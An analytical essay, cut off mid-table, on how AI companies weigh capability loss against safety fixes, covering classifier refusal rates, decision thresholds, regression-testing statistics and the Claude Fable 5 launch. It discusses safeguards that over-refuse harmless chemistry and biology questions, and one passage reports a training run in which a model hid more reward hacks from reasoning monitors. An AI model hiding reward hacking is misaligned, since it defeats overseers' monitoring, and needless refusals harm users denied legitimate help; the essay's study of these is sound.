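With the improved classifiers, fewer than 5% of test attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the model took 23.7% more computing. Sharma and colleagues judged these increases acceptable, writing that the classifiers "maintain deployment viability".

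A year later, several of the same researchers took a different view, writing in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that the 2025 system's refusals and extra computation had "limited the deployment viability". They calibrated their new classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In December 2025 they ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

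The same article describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, which makes the new design look better than it was. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own copy of the previous design, along with two intermediate ones:

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (previous design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
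| One classifier reading request and answer together | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The drop from the previous design's 0.073% to 0.050% was only about a third. Most of the improvement since 2025 therefore came before the final design, probably from a stricter cut-off and better training. The final system also refused slightly more than the two-stage system above it. The researchers preferred it anyway, and the clearest reason is that it needed about an eighth of the computing. It also looks safer, but testers would have found only one or two weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on the two-stage system, so finding one in the final system is weak evidence of a difference.

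The researchers had lowered the refusal rate they would accept. The 2025 paper called a rate of 1.74% "acceptable" for another version of the system and 44% impractical, so the limit could have been anywhere between the two. By 2026, the researchers considered even 0.38% too high. Where the papers state numerical limits, they give no reason for those figures.

The shift has a sensible explanation. A loss of performance is easier to accept when no other method gives the same protection with a smaller loss, and by 2026 one did. But in that case "viable" meant roughly "the best we can do at the moment", which doesn't help somebody decide whether to accept the next fix. An unwritten threshold can change with the technology, commercial pressure or the team's mood, and an outsider can't tell which of these changed it. This one became stricter, but it could have become looser with as little notice.

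The average increase in blocked traffic also understates the effect on chemists. The 2025 classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry questions from ordinary users, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They blocked 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a science test. Sharma and colleagues considered the 3.4% fairly moderate and expected larger classifiers to do better. Chemists might not consider it moderate, and a company that wants to protect them needs a separate cap for them.

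### A safety floor

A company can also reverse the roles of safety and performance. It decides how many attacks it will let succeed, and among the versions that meet that standard it picks the one that loses the least performance:

$$\min_v \ L(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(v) \le a$$

L(v) is the performance that version v loses, A(v) is the share of attacks that succeed against it, and a is the safety floor. OpenAI's promise to prefer the least disruptive safeguard works roughly this way. So did the launch of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic "tuned first for robustness", leaving most of the work on false positives until later.

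If the floor in the worked example is 2%, the fix passes and the old version fails. The company should still check whether a milder version could reach 2% while losing less than 0.8 points. If the floor is 0.5%, the fix fails however little performance it loses, and so does the model already on sale. Neither decision depends on the one-point threshold.

This is the natural rule when the harm could be enormous and irreversible. The danger is that it sets no limit on lost performance. A team that puts robustness first can end up with something like the 44% prototype, and a safeguard that refuses almost half of all requests may not last, because the company will be under pressure to remove it.

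A floor also depends on the attacks the company knows about. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives an extreme version called the pessimistic threshold, which is the lowest score that the classifier gives to any known harmful item. With the cut-off there, the classifier catches every known item. The test used 100 harmful items, and a classifier that catches all 100 could still have a true miss rate of almost 3%. Even that figure assumes that future harmful items will resemble the old ones, and attackers will try to make them different.

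Such a cut-off also can't rise when the company adds a newly discovered harmful item to the list, because the lowest score either stays the same or falls. Refusals can therefore only increase until somebody retrains the classifier, and one unusual item with a very low score could cause a lot of harmless traffic to be blocked.

A large loss of performance is also not evidence that a model has reached the floor. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and complied with only 0.30% of the harmful ones. Because the result compares different models, it doesn't show that a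 company can loosen one classifier's cut-off without reducing safety. But it does mean that a company with a safeguard that greatly reduces performance should look for a better one before concluding that safety requires the loss.

### Comparing expected costs

A company can follow any of these rules without checking whether the extra safety is worth the lost performance. To check that, it has to measure both on the same scale. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general method, which is to choose the action with the lower expected cost.

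For a filter, let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, C the cost of blocking a harmless request, and H the harm of allowing a dangerous one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is dangerous, so its expected cost is pH. The company should block when allowing would cost more:

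$$pH > (1-p)C$$

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(C + H) > C, so the cut-off is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+H}$$

With C = 1 and H = 10,000, p* is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The company should block a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless, because even a 0.1% chance of danger is ten times the cut-off. This is the logic behind a safety margin. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

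The answer depends almost entirely on H:

| Harm of one dangerous answer, in blocked harmless requests | Block if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

When H is large, a tenfold error in H produces a tenfold error in the cut-off. H is very hard to estimate. For a question about a dangerous pathogen, it is roughly the chance that the answer leads to a disaster multiplied by the size of the disaster. One expert might put that chance at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, so their cut-offs would differ by a factor of about a thousand, and there have been too few past cases to show who is right.

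The classifier's probabilities also have to be accurate enough for the cut-off to work. Few classifiers can reliably distinguish a request with a 0.01% chance of being dangerous from one with a 0.1% chance. Elkan noted that some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme, and advised finding the cut-off for these by experiment instead of taking it from the formula.

C is easier to estimate, but it varies from user to user, and the company can change it. Falling back to a weaker model usually hurts the user less than a refusal. If the fallback halves C, it also roughly halves p*, so the company should block more requests. This is a good reason to combine a wide safety margin with a fallback, provided the weaker answer is good enough.

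Medicine has a version of the same formula. In the model of Pauker and Kassirer, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above

$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H_t}$$

B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H_t is the harm of treating a healthy one (the original paper calls it H). This is p* in different letters, because treating a healthy patient corresponds to blocking a harmless request. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, note that doctors have not used the model widely, and add a weight for the patient's own values. With this weight, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before treatment makes sense. The patient has a good claim to choose the weight because they face both the disease and the side effects. With an AI filter, the user loses the answer but strangers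 face most of the danger, so it is much less clear whose values should count.

The formula is perhaps most useful in reverse, since every cut-off implies a value for H. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a company that blocks requests with at least a 5% chance of being dangerous is treating a missed dangerous request as 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. If its executives find that figure absurd for questions about nerve gas, their cut-off is wrong, even if none of them can name the right value of H.

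Rules that seem neutral also contain such a value. Besides its pessimistic threshold, *Beyond Red-Teaming* uses an "optimal" threshold that maximises the share of harmful items caught plus the share of harmless items allowed. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, that threshold is right only if H is about 10,000 times C.

In the worked example, the company also has to know how common attacks are. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack and that the test results hold for real users. Out of a million requests, 100 are attacks. The fix stops three that would have succeeded, but it also causes about 8,000 ordinary tasks to fail. It is therefore worthwhile if a successful attack is more than about 2,700 times as bad as a failed task. The company should accept the fix at H = 10,000 and reject it at H = 1,000. If attacks are ten times rarer, the loss is still 0.8 points, but the break-even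 figure rises to about 27,000, and the company should reject the fix even at H = 10,000.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that a rule based on costs puts no explicit limit on either kind of error. If H is high enough, following the formula can mean blocking a third of all traffic. A company could reasonably use the formula to check whether a cap or a floor is roughly in the right place, but not as the only basis for the decision.

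### A constraint built into training

The other rules help a company judge an existing fix, but developers can also try to prevent the loss during training. Sun and colleagues, who defined the safety tax as a subtraction in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, propose a way to do this.

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that improves safety. The developer first picks some skills to protect, such as truthfulness, and uses a small set of examples of each to calculate the direction in which the model's errors on that skill would grow fastest. This direction is the gradient. The developer then removes from each safety step the part that lies along any of those gradients, so that

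$$\langle g_i, \Delta\theta \rangle = 0 \quad \text{for every protected skill } i$$

where g_i is the gradient for skill i and Δθ is the step. The expression is zero when the two are at right angles. A very small step in such a direction makes the model safer while leaving its errors on the protected skills almost unchanged.

In one set of tests, 100 to 200 examples per skill were enough to protect several abilities. In another, training took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety training and 4 hours 5 minutes for the common alternative of mixing in a lot of general data.

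The constraint helped, but it did not remove the loss. Two rounds of ordinary safety training cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 67.28 to 43.25. With the constraint, the score was 57.67, still almost ten points below the original. Qwen2.5-7B's general-knowledge score fell further with the constraint (from 73.50 to 70.64) than without it (to 72.14). The constraint also lowered Llama's safety score on WildChat prompts, to 45.80 compared with 59.40 without it.

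These gaps have two causes. The equation holds only for very small steps, and the errors it leaves out can build up over a long training run. The equation also covers only the skills on the developer's list. When Sun and colleagues protected helpfulness alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.94% on SimpleQA, a hard test of facts. When they protected truthfulness as well, the model scored 3.35%, about the same as before safety training. They warn that the method doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its score on every test.

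*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a related constraint. The safety change Δ to a table of the model's parameters, W, must satisfy ΔK = 0, where K holds the signals that reach W when the model reads general text. Then (W + Δ)K = WK, so that part of the model responds to those signals exactly as before. The guarantee applies to text represented in K, and the developer has to choose that text.

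A constraint of this kind is a good way to reduce the performance lost to a fix, but the company still needs another rule to decide whether to release the result. If the developers in the worked example had used such a constraint, they would know from the 0.8-point loss that the protection was incomplete, but not whether the loss was too large.

### The choice of baseline

Whichever rule the company uses, it measures the loss from some baseline. Small losses can add up if that baseline is always the version now in use, which is the obvious choice because customers will notice the difference from it. If each of ten fixes lowers performance by 1% from the version before it, the model keeps 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of its original performance. Every fix would pass a 1% limit, but together they would lower a score of 80 to about 72.

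Medical researchers call the same problem biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* that a treatment slightly worse than the standard can pass a non-inferiority trial, because the loss is within the margin, and then become the standard for the next trial. After several rounds, patients may be getting a much weaker treatment even though no single trial went wrong. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about stents and artificial valves when makers test each generation only against the one before. Some of those trials allowed the new device a rate of bad outcomes more than one and a half times that of the treatment it was compared with.

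It is harder to say how much biocreep happens. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. In their main scenario, a treatment that passed had a median 56% chance of being worse than the one it was tested against. That scenario assumed that 69% of the new treatments were worse before testing, and on average the trials reduced that share to 52%. When the researchers assumed that half were worse, the trials reduced the share to 36%. The margins did filter out some worse treatments, but fewer than a patient might hope, though "worse" here includes treatments that are only slightly worse.

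The remedy in *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, is to base the margin partly on the original trials that compared the older drug with a placebo. For an AI model or any other product, the equivalent is a frozen baseline, an early version that the company keeps and retests with each fix. A company could allow each fix to reduce performance by up to 1% from the previous version, and all fixes together to reduce it by up to 3% from the frozen one. Three fixes that each reduced performance by 1% would pass, with a total loss of 2.97%, but a fourth would fail.

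A frozen baseline gets less useful as the product improves. If new training raises a model's score from 80 to 90 and safety fixes then take away eight points, the model still beats the old version, so the comparison shows no loss. To measure how much performance the fixes remove, the company has to test the new model with and without them. Engineers can easily switch off a filter for a test, but retraining is harder to measure because the company has to keep a copy of the model that never had the safety training, and keeping it may be dangerous.

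The company also has to measure safety and performance from the same baseline. Elkan shows how easily people get this wrong, using a set of costs that researchers published for bank loans. It counted the lost profit from turning away a good customer but assigned no cost to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. A company makes a similar mistake if it compares a new filter's safety with having no filter, but its refusals with those of the old filter. The comparison then counts all of the new filter's protection but only some of its refusals.

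In the worked example, suppose the version scoring 80.0% already includes two earlier safety fixes, and the model scored 81.5% before them. The new fix lowers the current version's score by 0.8 points, which is within the threshold, but it brings the total loss from the original to 2.3 points. If the company meant one point to be the most this model should ever lose to safety fixes, the first two fixes had already passed that limit, with a loss of 1.5 points.

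## Measuring whether a fix stays within the threshold

The 0.8-point loss in the worked example is within the one-point cap, but it is an estimate from a limited set of tasks, and another set would have given a slightly different figure. The true loss, averaged over all the tasks of that kind that users might bring, could easily be more than one point. How sure the company can be that the loss is within the cap depends on which tasks it chose, what it compared and, above all, how many tasks it ran.

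### Choosing the tasks

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that ordinary harmless tasks rarely set off a model's safety mechanisms. A school mathematics test can show whether retraining damaged the model's skills, but a filter could block half of all legitimate biology questions without changing the score. To catch that, the company also needs to test the model on legitimate questions from the field the filter covers and on harmless requests that look suspicious. It should report those results separately, because such requests are rare in ordinary use.

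Questions that both versions always get right, or always get wrong, cost money to run but don't help tell the versions apart. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends dropping questions whose result is unlikely to change. The paper cuts one large test, MMLU-Pro, by almost half while keeping most of the questions whose result did change. A company that sets its limit in percentage points still has to count the dropped questions in the total. Otherwise, after a cut of that size, the same number of lost answers will look like about twice the loss.

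### Fixing the baseline

A baseline must specify more than the model's name, because the score also depends on the system prompt, the amount of reasoning the model may do, its tools and the program that marks the answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for picking the final answer out of a model's text, and the score on the mathematics test GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% for identical output. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend "version-locked" evaluation, and for a safety fix that means keeping everything the same except the fix.

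Even then, a model's answers to the same question will vary a little, because computers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing. Kübler and colleagues note that this happens even at the setting that should remove all randomness. It therefore helps to compare the old version with itself first, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test. If the old version disagrees with itself on 8% of items, a fix that produces 10% disagreement has probably changed very little. If the null test shows a clear loss in performance, something is wrong with the test.

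### Running both versions on the same items

Some sets of questions are harder than others, so a company that tests the original and fixed versions of a model on different sets will confuse the difference in difficulty with the effect of the fix. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends giving both versions the same questions and comparing their scores on each question.

Suppose the company in the worked example runs 6,200 tasks and the versions disagree on 10% of them, or 620. The old version alone solves 335 of these and the new version alone solves 285. The net loss is 50 tasks, or 0.81 points. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in such an estimate:

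$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{620 - 50^2/6200}}{6200} \approx 0.0040$$

Here b is the number of tasks that only the old version solved, c is the number that only the new version solved, and n is the total number of tasks. The standard error is 0.40 points. If the company had tested each version on a separate set of 6,200 tasks, the standard error would have been about 0.72 points, and the company would have needed more than three times as many tasks to reduce it to 0.40.

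The 10% disagreement rate is an assumption. Kübler and colleagues give it as a usual figure for models that engineers have altered to run more cheaply. In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median was 12%. Safety retraining may change more answers than compression does, so the company should measure the disagreement in a small trial before it plans the full test.

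The formula also assumes the items are independent. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong together. On one such reading test, DROP, Miller found the correct standard error was about three times the one the formula gives, so reaching a given precision takes about nine times as many items as the formula implies. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites an analysis by Messing in which typical testing software reported standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

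### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If the company had run only 1,000 tasks, with 54 solved only by the old version and 46 only by the new one, the loss would again be 0.8 points, but the standard error would rise to one point. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true loss in 95% of such tests, would run from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 2.8.

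That interval includes both zero and a loss of 2.8 points, almost three times the threshold, so the test was too small to show whether the loss is acceptably small. Many reports would still describe the result as "no significant difference" because the interval includes zero. A company that accepted such results as proof that a fix stays within the threshold could get nearly any fix approved by testing it less.

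*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) calls it invalid to treat an interval that contains zero as evidence that two methods are alike. The mistake is common in the neighbouring field of model compression. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated in advance how large a loss would count as negligible.

A significant difference doesn't settle the question either, because it shows that a loss is real, not whether it is small enough. Kübler and colleagues measured a drop of 0.79 points in one compressed model, with a p-value of 0.0000169, so chance alone would almost never produce so large a drop. By a rough calculation from the p-value, the true loss could have been as high as 1.1 points, so this model would also have failed a one-point threshold.

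The right test is whether the whole confidence interval lies inside the threshold. For a limit on losses, only the upper end matters, since nobody objects to an improvement:

$$\hat{L} + 1.645 \times SE < m$$

L̂ is the measured loss and m is the regression threshold. Using 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, so a fix whose true loss is one point or more will pass by chance at most 5% of the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* lowers that limit to 2.5% by using 1.96 instead, and says the threshold must be set before there is any data.

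With 6,200 tasks, the bound in the worked example is 0.81 + 1.645 × 0.40 = 1.47 points, so the fix fails. To pass on that many tasks, its measured loss would have had to be below about 0.34 points.

### How many items the test needs

The company can work out the size of the test beforehand. To pass, the measured loss has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true loss L has to be a further 0.842 standard errors lower. (The 80% is the test's power, the chance that a fix which deserves to pass will do so.) The gap between the threshold and the true loss must therefore be 2.487 standard errors. With a share d of items on which the versions disagree, the standard error is about √(d/n), which gives

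$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m - L}\right)^2$$

If the fix causes no loss, d is 10% and the threshold is one point, then n = (2.487 × 0.316 / 0.01)², or about 6,200 items. If the true loss is 0.8 points, the gap between the loss and the threshold shrinks from 1 point to 0.2. A gap one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many items, or about 155,000.

| Threshold | True loss | Items needed at 5% disagreement | At 10% | At 20% |
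|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0 | 3,090 | 6,180 | 12,400 |
| 1 point | 0.5 points | 12,400 | 24,700 | 49,500 |
| 1 point | 0.8 points | 77,300 | 155,000 | 309,000 |
| 2 points | 0.8 points | 2,150 | 4,290 | 8,590 |

Few public tests are close to this large. HumanEval, a well-known programming test, has 164 problems, so each problem counts for 0.6 points. At 10% disagreement, the upper bound on the loss would still be about four points for a fix with no measured loss.

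A filter can be much easier to measure than retraining, because it blocks some of the model's answers without changing the rest. The company can run the model once, save the answers and check which ones the filter would have blocked. If the filter blocks correct answers on 0.8% of tasks and changes nothing else, the results with and without it differ on only those tasks, and a test of about 12,000 tasks is enough to confirm that the loss is under one percentage point.

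It may not be feasible to run the 155,000 tasks needed for a retrained model with a true loss of 0.8 points. Singh advises running more items, widening the threshold and saying so, or reporting the loss and its interval without claiming that the model passed. Widening the threshold is reasonable before the test, but doing it after the results are in amounts to having no threshold.

A failed test also doesn't prove that the loss is too large. In the worked example, the best estimate is 0.8 points, and without other evidence the odds are about two to one that the true loss is under one point. Requiring proof that the loss is small enough makes sense for a change that only saves money. It is harsher for a safety fix, because the old version, which 4% of attacks get past, stays in use while the company collects more data. When the danger is serious, it may be better to release the fix and keep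 measuring, as long as the company admits that it hasn't confirmed the loss is within the threshold.

### Rare false positives

Anthropic's newest Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.05% of real requests. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 would contain 2.5 flagged requests on average. A tester would most often see two or three but could easily see none or five.

Suppose the tester sees three failures in 5,000 samples, or 0.06%. An exact confidence interval, which the software library *evalci* (2026) can calculate, runs from about 0.012% to 0.175%, a 14-fold range. Even if the tester sees no failures, n samples can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3/n, as *RidgeFill* (2026) explains. Here that is 0.06%, which is higher than the rate the tester hoped to confirm. The company would need about 21,000 samples to have an 80% chance of showing that a classifier with a true rate of 0.05% stays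 below 0.1%.

The meaning of the rate also depends on what the company counts. If a classifier blocks a share r of harmless requests, and blocks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one block in k requests is

$$1 - (1-r)^k$$

If each request has a 0.05% chance of being blocked, a session of 10 requests has a 0.5% chance of at least one block. An agent that needs 100 requests to finish a job has a 4.9% chance, and a person who sends 200 requests a month has a 9.5% chance. A limit of 0.1% could therefore be easy to meet or impossibly strict, depending on whether it applies to requests or to users. Anthropic's 2025 test counted refused conversations, while the 0.05% refers to requests, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

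Blocks are also unlikely to be independent. If 1,000 users send 200 requests each, a block rate of 0.05% means 100 blocked requests. If those blocks fall at random, about 95 users see one, and nearly all of them see only one. If they all fall on five biologists, only 0.5% of users see a block, but each of the five loses a tenth of their requests. The company needs the rate per request to track the classifier. To judge the harm, it needs the rate per user, with the worst-affected users listed separately.

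### What an average hides

An average loss of 0.8 points could mean that every user loses 0.8 points, or that 5% of users lose 16 points and the rest lose nothing.

Users differ in language, among other things. Yoon and colleagues copied four large open models and disabled the copies' refusals by removing from their parameters a pattern that refusals depend on. Each original and its copy answered 300 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in each of six languages, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The helpfulness lost to safety is roughly the share of comparisons that the copy without refusals won. The table shows how much greater this loss was, on average, in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English.

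| Model | Extra cost outside English, in points | Extra cost when answers were of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues found that safety measures clearly reduced performance more in other languages than in English for only two of the four models, which doesn't fully support their conclusion that people who use other languages consistently lose more. Qwen3 lost less performance outside English, apparently because its safety mechanisms often failed to respond in other languages, which would leave those users less protected.

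Refusals explained only part of the lost performance. On two of the three prompt sets, disabling refusals barely changed how often the models refused, and most of the loss came from less practical or less complete answers. The judge seems reliable enough for this purpose, since it agreed with a native speaker 88 to 93% of the time when both picked a winner.

Checking every group takes many test items because each group needs a full-sized test. Suppose the company requires a fix to pass separately in six languages, with 6,200 items in each. A fix that does no damage has an 80% chance of passing in any one language but only a 0.8⁶, or 26%, chance of passing in all six. To raise the chance of passing in all six to 80%, the company would need about 11,800 items per language. A looser limit for each language, alongside the strict one for the average, is probably more realistic.

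Averages also hide tasks that used to work and now fail. In the worked example, the net loss of 50 tasks comes from 335 that stopped working and 285 that started working. A programmer who relied on one of the 335 gains little from the 285. In Singh's comparisons, the median share of items whose result changed was about five times the median change in score. Both versions had exactly the same score in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. Some of these changes are due to chance, so the company should rerun the 335 tasks several times on both versions. The worrying tasks are those that the old version nearly always solves and the new one nearly always fails.

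Running each task several times can also reveal a loss of reliability. For example, one model might always solve the same 80% of tasks and never solve the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both score 80% on a standard test, but over five tries the first solves 80% of tasks every time and the second only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A fix that turned the first model into the second would show no loss on the standard test, but people who need dependable answers would notice.

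Repeating questions also reduces noise. In Miller's example, asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions remains a source of error.

### Testing on real traffic

No set of test questions covers everything that users do. In a shadow test, the company sends a copy of each real request to the new version and records the answer, while the user sees only the old version's answer. This doesn't disrupt anyone's work, and it lets the company count how many requests the fix would have blocked.

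Shadow tests work best for filters. With a retrained model, the user's next message responds to the old version's answer, so the comparison is valid for only one turn. Agents are harder still to test this way, because two versions can't both edit the same files or send the same email. The company also pays to generate every answer twice, and it needs permission to use people's conversations this way.

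After that, the usual step is a small A/B test, though user ratings can mislead, as they did with GPT-4o.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In spring 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an AI executive at the chip company AMD who called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". On April 23, the company explained what had happened in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It had made three separate changes, none of which was a safety fix:

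| Change | Released | Withdrawn or fixed | What the tests had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly worse results, much less delay |
| Deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 | April 10 | Nothing; a bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 | April 20 | No regression in several weeks of testing |

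Each of these went wrong for a different reason. The tests detected the loss from reduced reasoning, and Anthropic accepted it for the sake of speed. Users disagreed, and Anthropic later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff". More test items wouldn't have helped, because the company had misjudged how much loss its users would tolerate.

The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a condition few tests would simulate, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

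The instruction to write less passed the tests Anthropic had chosen. When the company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, about 700 tasks of the right kind would normally have been enough to detect it. Adding more tasks like those in the original tests might still not have revealed it.

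The user reports were also hard to interpret. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the overall effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had described almost the same problem with earlier bugs seven months before.

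Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. For any change that might make the model less capable, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before the rollout continues. These measures would also suit safety fixes, but a slow rollout leaves some users unprotected for longer.

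### Measuring the safety gain

A company also needs to estimate how much safety it gained in exchange for the lost performance, and that estimate has its own error. In the worked example, the fix cuts successful attacks from 4% to 1%. If the testers tried 100 attacks, only one succeeded, and the true rate could be as high as 4.7%. The result wouldn't show that the fix meets a 2% safety floor, or even that it beats the old version's 4%. With 10 successes in 1,000 attacks, the upper bound is 1.7%, which meets the floor. But that bound assumes 1,000 separate attacks, and many collections repeat the same trick in slightly different words.

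A larger sample doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google was studying reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, so anyone who judged the run by what the model wrote would have thought it had become much safer.

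But in the solutions themselves, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, talk about hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. A company that had accepted a capability regression in return for that 61% would have ended up with a model that was less capable and harder to monitor.

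## Claude Fable 5: a wide filter, a government order and later narrowing

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that it knew would catch many harmless requests. By early September it had changed those filters at least four times, and a US government order had kept the model off the market for almost three weeks. The case is probably the fullest public record of a company setting and revising how much performance it will give up for safety, though most of the figures come from Anthropic.

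### The launch

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier fired, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in under 5% of sessions. But developers who used the model through their own programs got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

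The 5% is an average across users who do very different work. Anthropic had set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back to a weaker model, so a biologist lost nearly all of the new model's advantage in their own field. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting the weaker model.

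The system card also allows a rough estimate of the loss on programming tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of the trials. If those trials had been typical, Fable 5 should have lost about 1.1 points, a fifth of the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, but it lost 3.7. Perhaps the filter was triggered mostly on tasks where Opus 4.8 is much weaker, or perhaps changing models halfway through a task also lowers the score. The test has only 89 different tasks, so chance may explain part of the difference. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software repairs, Fable 5 scored only 0.3 points below Mythos 5.

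Anthropic accepted these losses to release the model sooner. In August, it wrote that waiting for much better filters would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". That estimate seems fair, since the narrower biology filter arrived 59 days after the launch. The wait might have been longer without the launch, because Anthropic planned to use stored customer requests to find false positives.

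Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the decision by arguing that the public was never going to get Mythos 5 without filters, so the alternative to using Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases was using it in all of them. This was a good argument at launch, when only a small group had used the unfiltered model and anyone who disliked Fable 5 could stay with Opus 4.8. It got weaker as people came to rely on Fable 5, because any new filter then took away something they already had.

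Anthropic's written dangerous-capability thresholds did not determine how wide the filters should be. The company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, though with less confidence than for earlier models, and it put the model in the lower of two risk tiers for cyberattacks. It added the new filters anyway. Mowshowitz called this "mitigation by vibes". He thought Anthropic's choices had been good so far, but that a written limit should be low enough to bind a company even when it would rather not be bound.

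### What the safety margin trades

Fable 5's cybersecurity filter blocked clearly harmful requests. According to Anthropic, it also blocked ambiguous requests that could serve either attack or defence, and requests that fell within a safety margin, which was much larger than for any earlier model.

A hypothetical example shows the drawback of a wider margin. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 dangerous ones, and the classifier ranks them all by how dangerous they look.

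| What the filter blocks | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Extra harmless requests blocked for each extra dangerous one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
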